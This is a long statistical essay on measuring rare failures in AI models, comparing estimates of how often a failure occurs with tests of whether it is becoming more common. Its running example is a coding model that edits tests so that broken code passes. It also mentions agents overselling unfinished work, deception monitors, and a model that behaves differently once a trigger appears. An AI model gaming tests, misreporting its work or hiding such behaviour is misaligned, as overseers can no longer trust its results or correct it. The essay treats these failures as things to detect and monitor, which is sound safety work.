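# Rare failures: detecting that they are becoming more common versus estimating how common they are

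## Two questions about a rare failure: how often it happens and whether it is becoming more common

A rare failure of an AI model is an unwanted output that occurs so seldom that ordinary testing produces few or no examples. Its level is the probability that a single try ends in the failure, for example 1 in 100,000. Its trend is the change in that probability over time or from one version of the model to the next. Statisticians worked on both in fields such as finance, manufacturing and physics long before language models existed. Language models add an enormous scale of use. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, events almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur once the public has the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range in which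 plain sampling requires too many tries to be practical.

Suppose a developer is training a language model to write software. Occasionally the model fails to fix a bug and instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The developer checks 200,000 attempts on Monday and finds 2 cases of test editing, then checks another 200,000 on Friday and finds 6. Nobody knows the true failure rate on either day. The developer has to decide whether to let training continue through the weekend as planned.

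A language model writes text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can lead to different answers. A rollout is one complete answer or attempt at a task. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in that process. Monday's model and Friday's model are two checkpoints from the same training run.

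A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then labels each rollout as a failure or not. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) worked with a small open model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to write code that compares two secret strings without leaking information through its running time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test, which a parser, a program that reads the structure of code, detects. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes using judges on 8,600 transcripts of real work to find a vaguer failure, "overselling success", which includes declaring an unfinished task done. Reasonable people could disagree about some of those labels, but hardly about the parser's.

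The developer might want to do any of three things with the two counts. The first is to estimate the level, which here is Friday's failure rate. The obvious guess is 6 in 200,000, or 3 in 100,000. The second is to test for a rise by deciding whether Friday's rate is higher than Monday's at all, since 6 failures against 2 might be luck. The third is to estimate the speed of the rise, and at face value the rate tripled in four days. A developer can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others, for example by being confident of a rise but not knowing whether the rate grew by half or tenfold.

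OpenAI's researchers make a similar distinction when they score their own forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed the openings of past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, and later compared its misbehavior with what happened in real use. They graded "directional accuracy" (whether they correctly forecast that a misbehavior would become more or less common) separately from "rate calibration" (how close the forecast rate was to the real one). Among the misbehaviors that they could also forecast by an older method, and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Their worst rate forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 per 100,000 responses against a real 35.2, though most of their forecasts came much closer. They also note that good calibration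 would give the direction too, since two accurate rates show the change between them. A forecast can still get the direction right when its rates are far off.

### Defining the level and the change

A trial is one rollout in which the failure could have happened, and the exposure is the number of trials. If 50,000 of Friday's rollouts involved tasks without any tests to edit, the exposure to test editing was the remaining 150,000, and the estimated level becomes 4 in 100,000.

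The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the level a compact formal definition. Let D be the distribution from which inputs x come, M(x) the model's action on that input, and C a detector that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The level is then

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

The level therefore depends on the model, the judge and the set of inputs, and it can change when only the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an extreme example of a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032, and then behaves completely differently. Its level might be far below one in a billion on today's documents, but it would be high on documents from 2032, with no change to the model.

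Researchers also differ in which source of randomness they study. Hilton's experiments drew random inputs and treated the model as deterministic. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) hold the input fixed and study the randomness in the model's sampling. In the software example, both the inputs and the model's sampled outputs vary, and the failure rate is an average over both.

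The rate ratio is the later level divided by the earlier one, and its estimate in the example is 3. Ratios suit rare failures better than differences do, because a rise of 2 in 100,000 triples the rate of a failure that happens once in 100,000 tries but barely changes the rate of one that happens once in ten.

On a graph with a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 are evenly spaced, each one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) above the last. Tripling a rate moves it up by 0.48 of that spacing wherever it starts, so a failure rate that triples at every checkpoint forms a straight line, whose slope shows how fast the rate is multiplying. On an ordinary scale, the same rate would look close to zero for most of the run and then rise steeply.

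### What chance does to small counts

Suppose Monday's true level was exactly 1 in 100,000. In 200,000 trials the developer should expect 2 failures, but any single test may turn up more or fewer. For n independent trials with level p, the exact probability of k failures is the binomial formula, C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose which k trials fail. When n is large and p small, C(n,k) pᵏ comes very close to (np)ᵏ/k!, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ comes very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Writing λ for the expected count np gives the Poisson approximation:

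P(k failures) ≈ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The distribution of the number of failures depends only on λ, the number of trials multiplied by the failure rate. It is the same for 200,000 trials at a rate of 1 in 100,000 as for 20 million trials at 1 in 10 million, because λ is 2 in both cases. If the developer repeats either test on an unchanged model, they will find no failures in 13.5% of tests, one in 27%, two in 27%, three in 18%, four in 9%, and five or more in 5%.

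The trials can have different probabilities of failure, as long as each is small, because λ is the sum of those probabilities. But the trials must be independent. If one badly written task causes the failure in dozens of rollouts, the counts will vary more than the formula predicts.

The same approximation shows that finding no failures in a test is weak evidence about how rare they are. Reichherzer and colleagues report that 2,000 rollouts per model typically returned no failure. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected count in 2,000 rollouts is 0.2, and the chance of finding nothing is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If the rate is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times lower, that chance is 99.98%, so an empty result is likely at either rate. With so few rollouts, Reichherzer and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer, and it took a few hundred thousand to find out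 by direct counting. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly warns that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million samples. The expected count there is 0.1, so the chance of seeing even one case is a little under 10%.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value through chance alone. For a Poisson count, it is roughly the square root of the count. Friday's 6 failures have a standard error of about 2.4, or 41% of the estimate, while 100 failures would have a standard error of 10, or 10%.

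A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times. The exact Poisson interval is 1.1 to 6.5 failures per 100,000 for Friday's count and 0.12 to 3.6 for Monday's, where the upper end is about thirty times the lower. The two intervals overlap, which leaves a rise in doubt but does not rule it out.

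A test for a rise can raise a false alarm, reporting a rise when the level has not changed, or it can miss a real rise. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Suppose Monday's level is 1 in 100,000, and the developer sounds the alarm if a later test of 200,000 rollouts contains 6 or more failures. If the level has not changed, 1.7% of such tests will raise a false alarm. If the level has tripled, the expected count is 6 and the power is 55%. If it has doubled, the power is only 21%. Lowering the threshold to 4 failures raises the power against a tripling to 85%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 14%.

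Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat Monday's level as known. The only evidence for that level is 2 failures, and a true level of 3 in 100,000 could easily have produced so few. Six failures would be a good reason to suspect a rise if the expected number were firmly established as 2, but they are a weaker reason when the 2 is itself a noisy count.

### Which decisions need which quantity

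Some decisions require knowing how often a failure happens. A company that will release a model only if it fails less than once in a million uses has to estimate the failure rate, or at least show that it is below that limit. Planning for harm also requires an estimate of the rate. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million per use should occur 100 times in 1 billion uses. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the true expected number is 10 or 1,000, and those may call for quite different precautions. Knowing only that the rate has doubled since the last version does not help here, because the earlier rate is also unknown.

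Yang and colleagues argue that only quantitative estimates let a developer judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, choose where to repair a model before release and decide how to spend human oversight. They are surely right about the first, but ranking repairs requires only knowing how common the failures are relative to one another. Demand for such evidence is also extending to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model tries things and earns rewards. If that documentation relies on a failure being rare enough, it needs at least an upper limit on how often the failure happens.

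Other decisions can rest on a trend. A developer who sees a failure becoming more common can read the failed rollouts, pause the run or return to an earlier checkpoint without knowing whether the rate went from 1 to 3 in a million or from 1 to 3 in a thousand. These steps take time and computing power, but the developer can reverse them. In the software example, 6 failures, up from 2, are enough to justify reading all eight transcripts and running more tests before the weekend, but not enough to justify announcing that the model now cheats three times as often.

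A rise in a behavior can be reason enough to look for its cause, though how common the behavior is still affects how urgently anyone looks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the habit did not look especially alarming at the time. When a later model brought a bigger jump, a second investigation led to a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI changed the reward so that it no longer favored mentions of such creatures. The word was common enough to count, so the example does not illustrate the statistics of rare events.

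When the possible harm is severe, a single event can be enough to justify a pause, without knowing how often the failure happens or whether it is becoming more common. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

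Crude estimates can also be enough to compare two models if their failure rates differ widely. The Alignment Research Center makes this argument about a model that only pretends to be harmless. Such a model would sometimes choose a catastrophic action on purpose, whereas a harmless model would almost never take such a complex action by accident. The argument is theoretical and depends on the difference being that large.

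However, the trend in a failure's rate is not enough to show that a model is safe. A failure that stays at 1 in 1,000 uses would still occur about a million times in a billion uses, while one that triples from 1 to 3 in 10 trillion would probably never occur in that many.

### A trend without a level

A developer may sometimes be able to establish that a rare failure is becoming more common without knowing how common it is. In a 2026 case from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, early estimates of how often a model would cheat on coding problems were 2 to 5 orders of magnitude too low. The trend in those estimates still predicted which kinds of cheating would emerge, although the researchers suspected that the prediction task was too easy.

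The claim holds when the main error is an unknown factor that multiplies every measurement equally. If the judge in the software example catches only one case of test editing in ten, both estimated levels are ten times too low, but the factor cancels when the developer divides Friday's level by Monday's. The factor has to be the same on both days, because a judge that caught one case in ten on Monday and three in ten on Friday would make test editing appear to triple even if its true rate hadn't changed. With plain counts of failures, the claim usually fails for modest changes, because a comparison includes the chance error of two counts and a level includes the error of only one.

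## Estimating the level and testing for a rise by counting failures

The precision of an estimated level depends on how many failures turn up, and hardly at all on how many trials it took to find them. With n trials at level p, the expected count is np and its standard error is roughly √(np). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

An expected 25 failures give an error of 20%, whether the model fails once in a hundred tries or once in ten million. But collecting 25 failures takes 2.5 million trials at a level of 1 in 100,000 and 250 million at 1 in 10 million. Halving the error takes four times as many trials at any level.

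### The exact interval for a count

For small counts the square root is a crude guide. Two failures, give or take twice their standard error, would run from below zero to 4.8, and a negative number of failures makes no sense. The exact Poisson interval avoids this. Its upper end, λ_U, is the expected count at which a result of k failures or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end, λ_L, is the expected count at which k failures or more would have that probability:

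P(k or fewer failures | λ_U) = 0.025

P(k or more failures | λ_L) = 0.025

Statistical software solves both equations directly, and dividing the two ends by n turns them into levels. The binomial version, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives nearly the same answer when failures are rare.

| Failures found | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper end divided by lower end | Trials needed to expect this many at 1 in 100,000 |
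|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | no limit | – |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7.2 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 4.6 | 800,000 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.5 | 2 million |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 | 10 million |

Reichherzer and colleagues cite a case in which counting works well. OpenAI ran a deception monitor over its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. That is about 170 flags, so the relative error is 1/√170, or 8%, and the exact interval runs from 0.145% to 0.198%. The rate at which the model deceives may differ from this flag rate, but the flag rate itself is well established because 1 in 590 is not very rare. If the true flag rate had been 1 in 100,000, the same test would have produced about one flag. The interval for a single flag runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, a factor of more than 200.

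### When a test finds no failures

If the level is p, all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the level at which this probability has dropped to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution for small medical trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and the approximation goes by the name "rule of three". (The table's first row has 3.7 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

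Reichherzer and colleagues' other example is a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with anti-scheming training. The upper limit is 3/2,800, or about 1 in 930, so the test gives good evidence against a level of 1 in 500, but not against 1 in 10,000. They also mention a 0.0% share of samples in the GPT-6 Astra system card (the safety report published with the model). Readers can't calculate an upper limit from that figure without knowing the number of samples.

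Drug regulators have used the rule for years. It entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulatory guidance now uses it to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials and surfaced only after the drug went on sale. According to the same review, the rule can, paradoxically, overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. This can happen because the limit depends on the size of the trial as much as on the danger of the drug.

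The same thing can mislead an AI developer. Suppose one model passes 2,800 rollouts without a failure and its successor passes 280,000. The upper limit drops from 1 in 930 to 1 in 93,000, yet the two models may fail equally often. A series of falling upper limits reflects larger tests and does not show a trend in the failure rate.

Some common software handles zeros badly. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that two standard intervals, Student's and the bootstrap (which resamples the observed data), can collapse to the range from 0 to 0 when every observation is zero, which implies certainty that the event cannot happen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar problem with intervals based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. It recommends either Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval, arguing that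 exact intervals are wider than necessary.

That advice suits ordinary benchmarks better than rare failures. The paper's simulations drew the model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so very few of them involved a failure rate near 1 in 100,000. When a test finds one failure, the 95% Wilson interval for the expected count starts at 0.18. If the true expected count is 0.17, 16% of tests find at least one failure, and all of their intervals miss the true value. The 95% interval then contains the true value only 84% of the time. Exact intervals are wider, but they contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the failure rate.

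One shortcoming listed in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is that these limits jump as samples accumulate. After 3,000 clean rollouts, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. If the next rollout fails, the limit rises to about 1 in 630. This hardly seems a defect, since the first failure after 3,000 clean rollouts provides real information about the level.

### Comparing two counts

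The standard test for a change dates from 1940, when Przyborowski and Wilenski considered a buyer of clover seed who worries about dodder, a weed. A sample taken before shipping contains no dodder seeds, and an equal sample taken on arrival contains three. To judge whether the difference could be chance, they used only how the three seeds divide between the two samples, not how common dodder is in general.

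Suppose a developer runs n₁ trials at an earlier level p₁ and n₂ trials at a later level p₂, and finds m failures altogether. Given that total, the number of failures in the later batch follows a binomial distribution with m tries, in which each failure lands in the later batch with probability

q = n₂p₂ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) = n₂R / (n₁ + n₂R)

where R is the rate ratio p₂/p₁. The level itself has disappeared from the formula. With equal batches and no change, q is one half, and each failure is like the toss of a fair coin.

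If the failure rate hasn't changed, the chance that at least 6 of the 8 failures fall on Friday rather than Monday is the chance of getting 6 or more heads in 8 coin tosses, which is 37/256, or 14%. A developer who compares the two days every week would see a result like this about once in seven weeks even with no change in the rate, so 2 failures on Monday and 6 on Friday are not enough evidence to report a rise.

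Now suppose the counts had been 0 and 5. The chance of five heads in five tosses is 1/32, or 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for a one-sided test (a test for a rise only, not for a change in either direction). Friday's level would still be very uncertain. With 5 failures in 200,000 rollouts, it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8 per 100,000, a factor of seven. The size of the rise is even less certain. Because Monday's count was zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and its one-sided 95% lower limit is only 1.2. The developer could therefore be fairly confident that test editing had become more common without having a useful estimate of how common it was or how much it had grown. That confidence would disappear if a single faulty task, included only in Friday's batch, had caused all five failures.

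With equal batches, five is also the smallest total that can pass at the 5% level, because four failures that all fall on Friday have a probability of 1/16. Counts are whole numbers, so the probability changes in steps, which makes the test cautious. Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated it in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, with equal batches and 11 to 60 expected failures in each. In two thirds of those settings, the actual false alarm rate was 4% or lower instead of the nominal 5%. A simple correction, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, and it brought the rate much closer to 5%. It would lower the probability for 2 and 6 failures from 14% to 9%.

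Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, propose a different remedy. Their test pools the two batches to estimate a common level, then calculates how often two batches at that level would differ by as much as the observed ones, relative to their standard error. For the clover seeds, the two-sided probability is 9%, against 25% for the older test. They also work through counts of 2 and 6, and get 17% against 29%. In their calculations, the new test always had more power, and its false alarm rate exceeded the nominal rate by a negligible amount. For a developer deciding whether to investigate, the added power is probably worth that small excess.

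The batches don't have to be the same size. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to write a secure version of a function that reads data files, and they counted failures by brute force at four successive training steps. The last column below gives the result of the conditional test for each fall in the failure rate.

| Training step | Failures / rollouts | Level per 100,000 | 95% interval | Probability of so large a fall by chance |
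|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 / 5,824 | 429 | 278 to 634 | – |
| 7 | 4 / 4,800 | 83 | 23 to 213 | 0.04% |
| 8 | 5 / 50,000 | 10 | 3 to 23 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 8 / 100,000 | 8 | 3 to 16 | 45% |

The fall from step 7 to step 8 is based on only nine failures, but four of them came from step 7, which had just 9% of the rollouts in that comparison. That split would be very unlikely if the level had stayed the same. The last two steps have more failures and far more rollouts, but comparing them gives no evidence of a change because their estimated levels are so close.

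### How many trials a comparison needs

A small relative error in a count is the same thing as a small absolute error in its logarithm. For a Poisson count with mean λ, the relative variance is λ/λ², so the variance of the logarithm is about 1/λ. The logarithm of the rate ratio is the difference between two such logarithms. Since the two batches have independent errors, the variances add:

Var(ln R̂) ≈ 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂

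Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the expected counts in the earlier and later batches, and R̂ is the estimated ratio. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the ratio has twice the variance of either level. Estimating the ratio as precisely as the level therefore takes twice as many failures in each of the two batches, or four times as many trials in total.

With 2 and 6 failures, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/2 + 1/6), or 0.82. The estimated ratio of 3 has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 15, which the exact binomial method widens to between 0.5 and 30. Three quarters of the variance comes from Monday's 2 failures, so more rollouts of Monday's checkpoint would be more useful than more of Friday's.

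The formula also shows how large a test has to be. Suppose the developer accepts a false alarm rate of 5% and wants 80% power. The true log ratio then has to lie about 2.49 standard errors above zero: 1.645 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 so that four tests in five clear it. Squaring gives

(ln R)² = 6.18 × (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂)

For a doubling measured in equal batches, the solution is about 19 expected failures before and 39 after. If the earlier level is 1 in 100,000, each batch needs 1.9 million trials, nearly 4 million altogether. Estimating the level with a 95% interval that reaches roughly a factor of two either way requires 1.96/√λ to equal ln 2, which takes 8 failures, or 800,000 trials. Detecting a doubling takes almost five times as many trials. Requiring 80% power explains a little of the gap, but a 95% interval of the same width for the ratio would still take about 16 failures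 in each batch, or 3.2 million trials altogether if the level hardly changed.

Larger rises take much less data to detect. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson computed sample sizes for the exact conditional test at the same 5% significance level and 80% power, and these sample sizes convert directly into expected numbers of failures.

| True rise | Expected failures before | Expected failures after | Total trials if the earlier level is 1 in 100,000 |
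|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 232 | 290 | 46 million |
| 1.5 times | 66 | 99 | 13 million |
| 2 times | 20 | 40 | 4 million |
| 3 times | 7 | 21 | 1.4 million |
| 7 times | 2 | 14 | 400,000 |

By the approximate formula, detecting a rise of about fourfold takes 800,000 trials, the same number as estimating the level to within a factor of two. Detecting a smaller rise takes more trials than estimating the level, and detecting a larger one takes fewer. The formula is only a guide when counts are small. Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, planned studies of tumors in mice and found that sample sizes based on the bell curve were smaller than those from the exact test but did not always achieve the intended power.

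The last two rows of Reichherzer and colleagues' counts show the opposite extreme. If the level really fell by a fifth between steps 8 and 9, from 10 to 8 per 100,000, a test would need about 2.8 million rollouts of each checkpoint to detect the fall with 80% power. They used 150,000 for the two checkpoints together, which was a sensible number for checking estimated levels, as they intended, but far too few to detect a change of that size.

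Ordinary safety benchmarks face the same difficulty at much higher failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated eight published test suites to see whether they could detect a halving of a model's harm rate from 1%. None had 80% power, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 prompts, would detect the halving 19% of the time. If none of those 400 prompts produced a harmful response, however, the rule of three would put the harm rate below 0.75%. The paper therefore distinguishes bounding one model's rate from comparing two models, and calls the comparison harder. That is clearly right for a halving, but it would not hold for a tenfold difference.

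### Using a well-known baseline

Because the two variances add, a developer can nearly eliminate one of them by measuring the earlier level very well. Suppose a long record has established a level of 1 in 100,000. The developer then tests a new checkpoint with 910,000 rollouts, expecting 9.1 failures if nothing has changed, and raises an alarm at 15 or more. The false alarm rate is about 4.5%, and the power against a doubling is 80%. This test needs fewer than half as many rollouts from the new checkpoint as a comparison of two equal batches would, and no more from the old one.

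Medical researchers use the same method. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of liver problems in 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. To raise the study's power, the researchers added a comparison group of 10,000 earlier patients and assumed that 0.5% of them would have liver problems. If the drug makes no difference, the expected counts are then about 6 and 50, and the standard error of the log ratio is 0.42. With a comparison group of only 1,250, it would have been 0.57.

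An AI developer needs to run a large baseline only once and can reuse it for every later checkpoint, but all those comparisons then share its error. A baseline estimate that is 20% too low inflates every later checkpoint's ratio to it by 25%, so a run of slightly raised ratios may have a single cause. The inputs and the judge also have to stay the same, which becomes harder to ensure as the baseline ages.

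### Testing for a trend across several checkpoints

A developer who has tested more than two checkpoints can use all of them. Suppose the batches of 200,000 rollouts from Monday to Friday contained 2, 1, 3, 4 and 6 failures. Poisson regression fits a rate that multiplies by a constant factor per unit of time:

ln(expected failures at time t) = ln(trials at time t) + a + bt

The constant a sets the level and b is the slope, so the rate multiplies by eᵇ each day. The term for the number of trials adjusts for batches of different sizes. Logistic regression is similar but uses the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the rate. When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the two methods give almost identical results.

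For these counts, the fitted growth is 44% a day, with a 95% interval from essentially zero to a doubling every day. The one-sided probability of a slope at least this steep arising by chance is about 3%, compared with 14% using Monday and Friday alone, so the three extra batches turned a weak suspicion into fair evidence. If the developer had known in advance that Friday would be the last day, splitting the same million rollouts between Monday and Friday would have given a more powerful test for a steady rise, but no information about the days between. A developer who repeats the test every day and stops at the first alarm needs a stricter threshold than 5%.

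The level disappears here too. López-Díaz (2003), in *A Nonparametric Test for Trends in the Occurrence of Rare Events*, sets out why. Suppose events happen at a rate of exp(a + bt) over a period of length T. If m events occur and S is the sum of their times, the log-likelihood, which measures how well given values of a and b fit the data, is

ma + bS − eᵃ(eᵇᵀ − 1)/b

For a fixed total m, the slope estimate depends on the data only through S. If there is no trend, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, whatever the level, and S has a known distribution with mean mT/2 and variance mT²/12. If the rate is rising, more of the events fall late in the period, which makes S larger. In the five daily batches, the 16 failures have an average position of 2.7 on a scale from 0 for Monday to 4 for Friday, compared with an expected 2 if there were no trend.

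López-Díaz also found that standard logistic regression, which does not hold the total fixed, has the small fault of raising too many false alarms. In simulated series of 100 observations with about ten events each, it detected a real trend 16.5% of the time, against 14.1% for a test based on the events' average position. With its threshold corrected for the false alarms, its detection rate fell to 14.5%. Tests based on the gaps between events did worse. In one set of simulations, such a test detected 37% of trends, while the average-position test detected 54%. Gaps omit part of the evidence, because if every failure falls in the last few rollouts, the gaps between them are the same however long the clean stretch before them was. In *How much do serial correlation and field significance affect trend detection*, Farris, Deidda and colleagues (2022) likewise found Poisson regression more powerful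 on counts of extreme rainfall than Mann–Kendall, a popular test that uses only the order of the values.

### A century of heavy rain in the Alps

Climate researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Frei and Schär (2001), in *Detection probability of trends in rare events*, asked how often a real trend in heavy rain would show up in a weather record. They simulated records, each with a trend of known size, and calculated the share in which logistic regression detected the trend. This share, which they call the detection probability, is the power of the test. They varied the length of the record, the size of the trend and the rarity of the event.

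In a record of one season a year for 100 years, the probability of detecting a change in frequency by a factor of 1.5 was 0.6 for an event that occurred once in 30 days on average and 0.2 for one that occurred once in 100 days. The difference is mostly because the rarer event leaves fewer cases in a record of the same length. A season has about 90 days, so the first record contains roughly 300 events and the second 90. By the variance formula for S, the standard error of the log change over the century is √(12/m), which is 0.20 for 300 events and 0.37 for 90. The true log change is ln 1.5, or 0.41, which is two standard errors in the first case and little more than one in the second.

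Frei and Schär then analysed measurements from 113 rain gauges in the Swiss Alps between 1901 and 1994. Many stations showed a statistically significant rise in the 30-day events in winter and autumn, which Schmidli and Frei (2003), in *20th century trends of extreme precipitation conditions in the Swiss Alps*, put at 20% to 80%. For events rarer than once in 100 days, most trends were not significant. Frei and Schär warned against taking this as evidence of no trend, because at a power of 0.2, as in their simulations, a test misses four out of five real trends of that size.

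A rise is easier to detect with many stations. Schmidli and Frei examined 104 gauges over the full century and counted days with unusually heavy rain for the station. In winter, 91 stations had a rising trend, and the rise was significant at 50 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. Neighboring gauges record many of the same storms, so the 104 stations amount to fewer than 104 independent tests, but the excess is too large to dismiss. An AI developer could similarly count failures across many separate tasks or environments, each of which has too few failures to reveal a trend by itself.

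Later records support the rise. MeteoSwiss' *More frequent and more intense heavy precipitation* reports that heavy one-day rain has become significantly more frequent throughout Switzerland since 1901. But Bauer and Scherrer (2024), in *The observed evolution of sub-daily to multi-day heavy precipitation in Switzerland*, found a peak in the 1980s followed by a decrease, which they attribute to natural variability. A single slope fitted to the whole century would not show that decrease.

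Even very large changes in the frequency of the most extreme events can go undetected. In *Statistical Limitations for Diagnosing Changes in Extremes from Climate Model Simulations*, Frei compared pairs of simulated 30-year periods by fitting a curve to the yearly maximums, a method that uses more of the data than counting does. It detected a doubling in the frequency of a once-in-5-years event about half the time. For a once-in-50-years event, it detected a doubling less than 20% of the time and even a fivefold change less than half the time. When both periods were three times as long, it detected a doubling for the 5-year event more than 90% of the time, but it still detected a threefold change for the 50-year event less than half the time.

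Chance can also produce a trend where there is none, or reverse a real one. In STARDEX's *Camouflage, Bluff, or Real?*, an information sheet from a European climate project, Frei shows two artificial century-long records with about one event every two years. The fitted rate more than doubles in the first, although the true rate never changes, and falls in the second, although the true rate doubles. With 50 events, the standard error of the log change is about 0.49, so each of these results has a probability of roughly 8%.

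The sheet's advice is to study intense events rather than catastrophic ones, because there are more intense events to count. A developer worried about test editing could track a milder and more common behavior, such as the model opening test files when the task gives it no reason to. If that happens once in 1,000 rollouts, detecting a doubling takes about 40,000 rollouts instead of 4 million. This helps only if the two behaviors rise together, which the developer would have to establish separately.

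## Why a change can be measured when the level cannot

When an unknown factor distorts every measurement equally, running more trials does not correct the estimated level, because more trials reduce only chance error. A developer can still measure the change in at least four situations, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

### A constant factor cancels

Suppose a monitor catches a share s of all failures and never flags a good rollout. If the true levels at two checkpoints are p₁ and p₂, the monitor's flag rates are sp₁ and sp₂, and

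sp₂ / sp₁ = p₂ / p₁

If the flag rate rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000, a developer who doesn't know s, the fraction of failures the monitor catches, can see that the failure rate tripled but can't tell whether it is now 3 per 100,000 or a hundred times higher. A low s does make the measured ratio noisier, because the expected number of flags in n rollouts with failure rate p is snp. A monitor that catches one failure in five needs five times as many rollouts as one that catches every failure to reach the same precision.

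If s doubles while the level stays the same, the flag rate doubles, just as it would if the level had doubled. If s instead doubles steadily over ten checkpoints because the monitor is improving, flags grow by about 7% per checkpoint even though the model hasn't changed.

Epidemiologists depend on this cancellation because health services never find every infection. They want to know a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people whom one patient infects, and they estimate it from the growth in reported cases. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* gives a formula that shows where the share of reported cases enters. For a single period t, the estimate approaches

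Rₜ = ρₜIₜ / Σᵤ wᵤ ρₜ₋ᵤ Iₜ₋ᵤ

where I is the number of infectious people, ρ is the share reported, and the weights w describe how long patients take to infect others. If ρ is constant, it cancels. Most models of Ebola had assumed that it was, but records of deaths outside hospitals showed that reporting varied from place to place and over time. Correcting for this made the estimates of transmission more accurate.

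*Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* reaches the same result for pandemic influenza. A constant reporting fraction does not bias the estimated reproduction number, but a rising one makes the estimate too high. For COVID-19, *Challenges in control of COVID-19* argues that constant under-reporting does not change the exponential trend, and the simulations in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* show an overestimate when the detected fraction rises steadily. A developer who keeps improving a monitor during a training run has the same problem as a health service that expands testing during an outbreak.

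False alarms do not cancel. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* gives the observed rate for medical database studies as

observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

where Se, the sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and Sp, the specificity, is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1 good rollout in 10,000. If the true level triples from 1 to 3 per 100,000, the observed rate goes from 10.8 to 12.4 per 100,000, an increase of only 15%. By the sample-size formula for two counts, detecting it takes about 5.6 million rollouts of each checkpoint, against about 850,000 without the false alarms.

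A constant false alarm rate cancels when the developer subtracts the two observed rates instead of dividing them. The difference here is 1.6 per 100,000, which is 80% of the true difference of 2. The observed change also has the same direction as the true change, so constant false alarms can hide a rise but can't create one. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science*, a paper on wildlife records from volunteers, lists the assumption of no false positives as a common drawback of existing methods for estimating trends.

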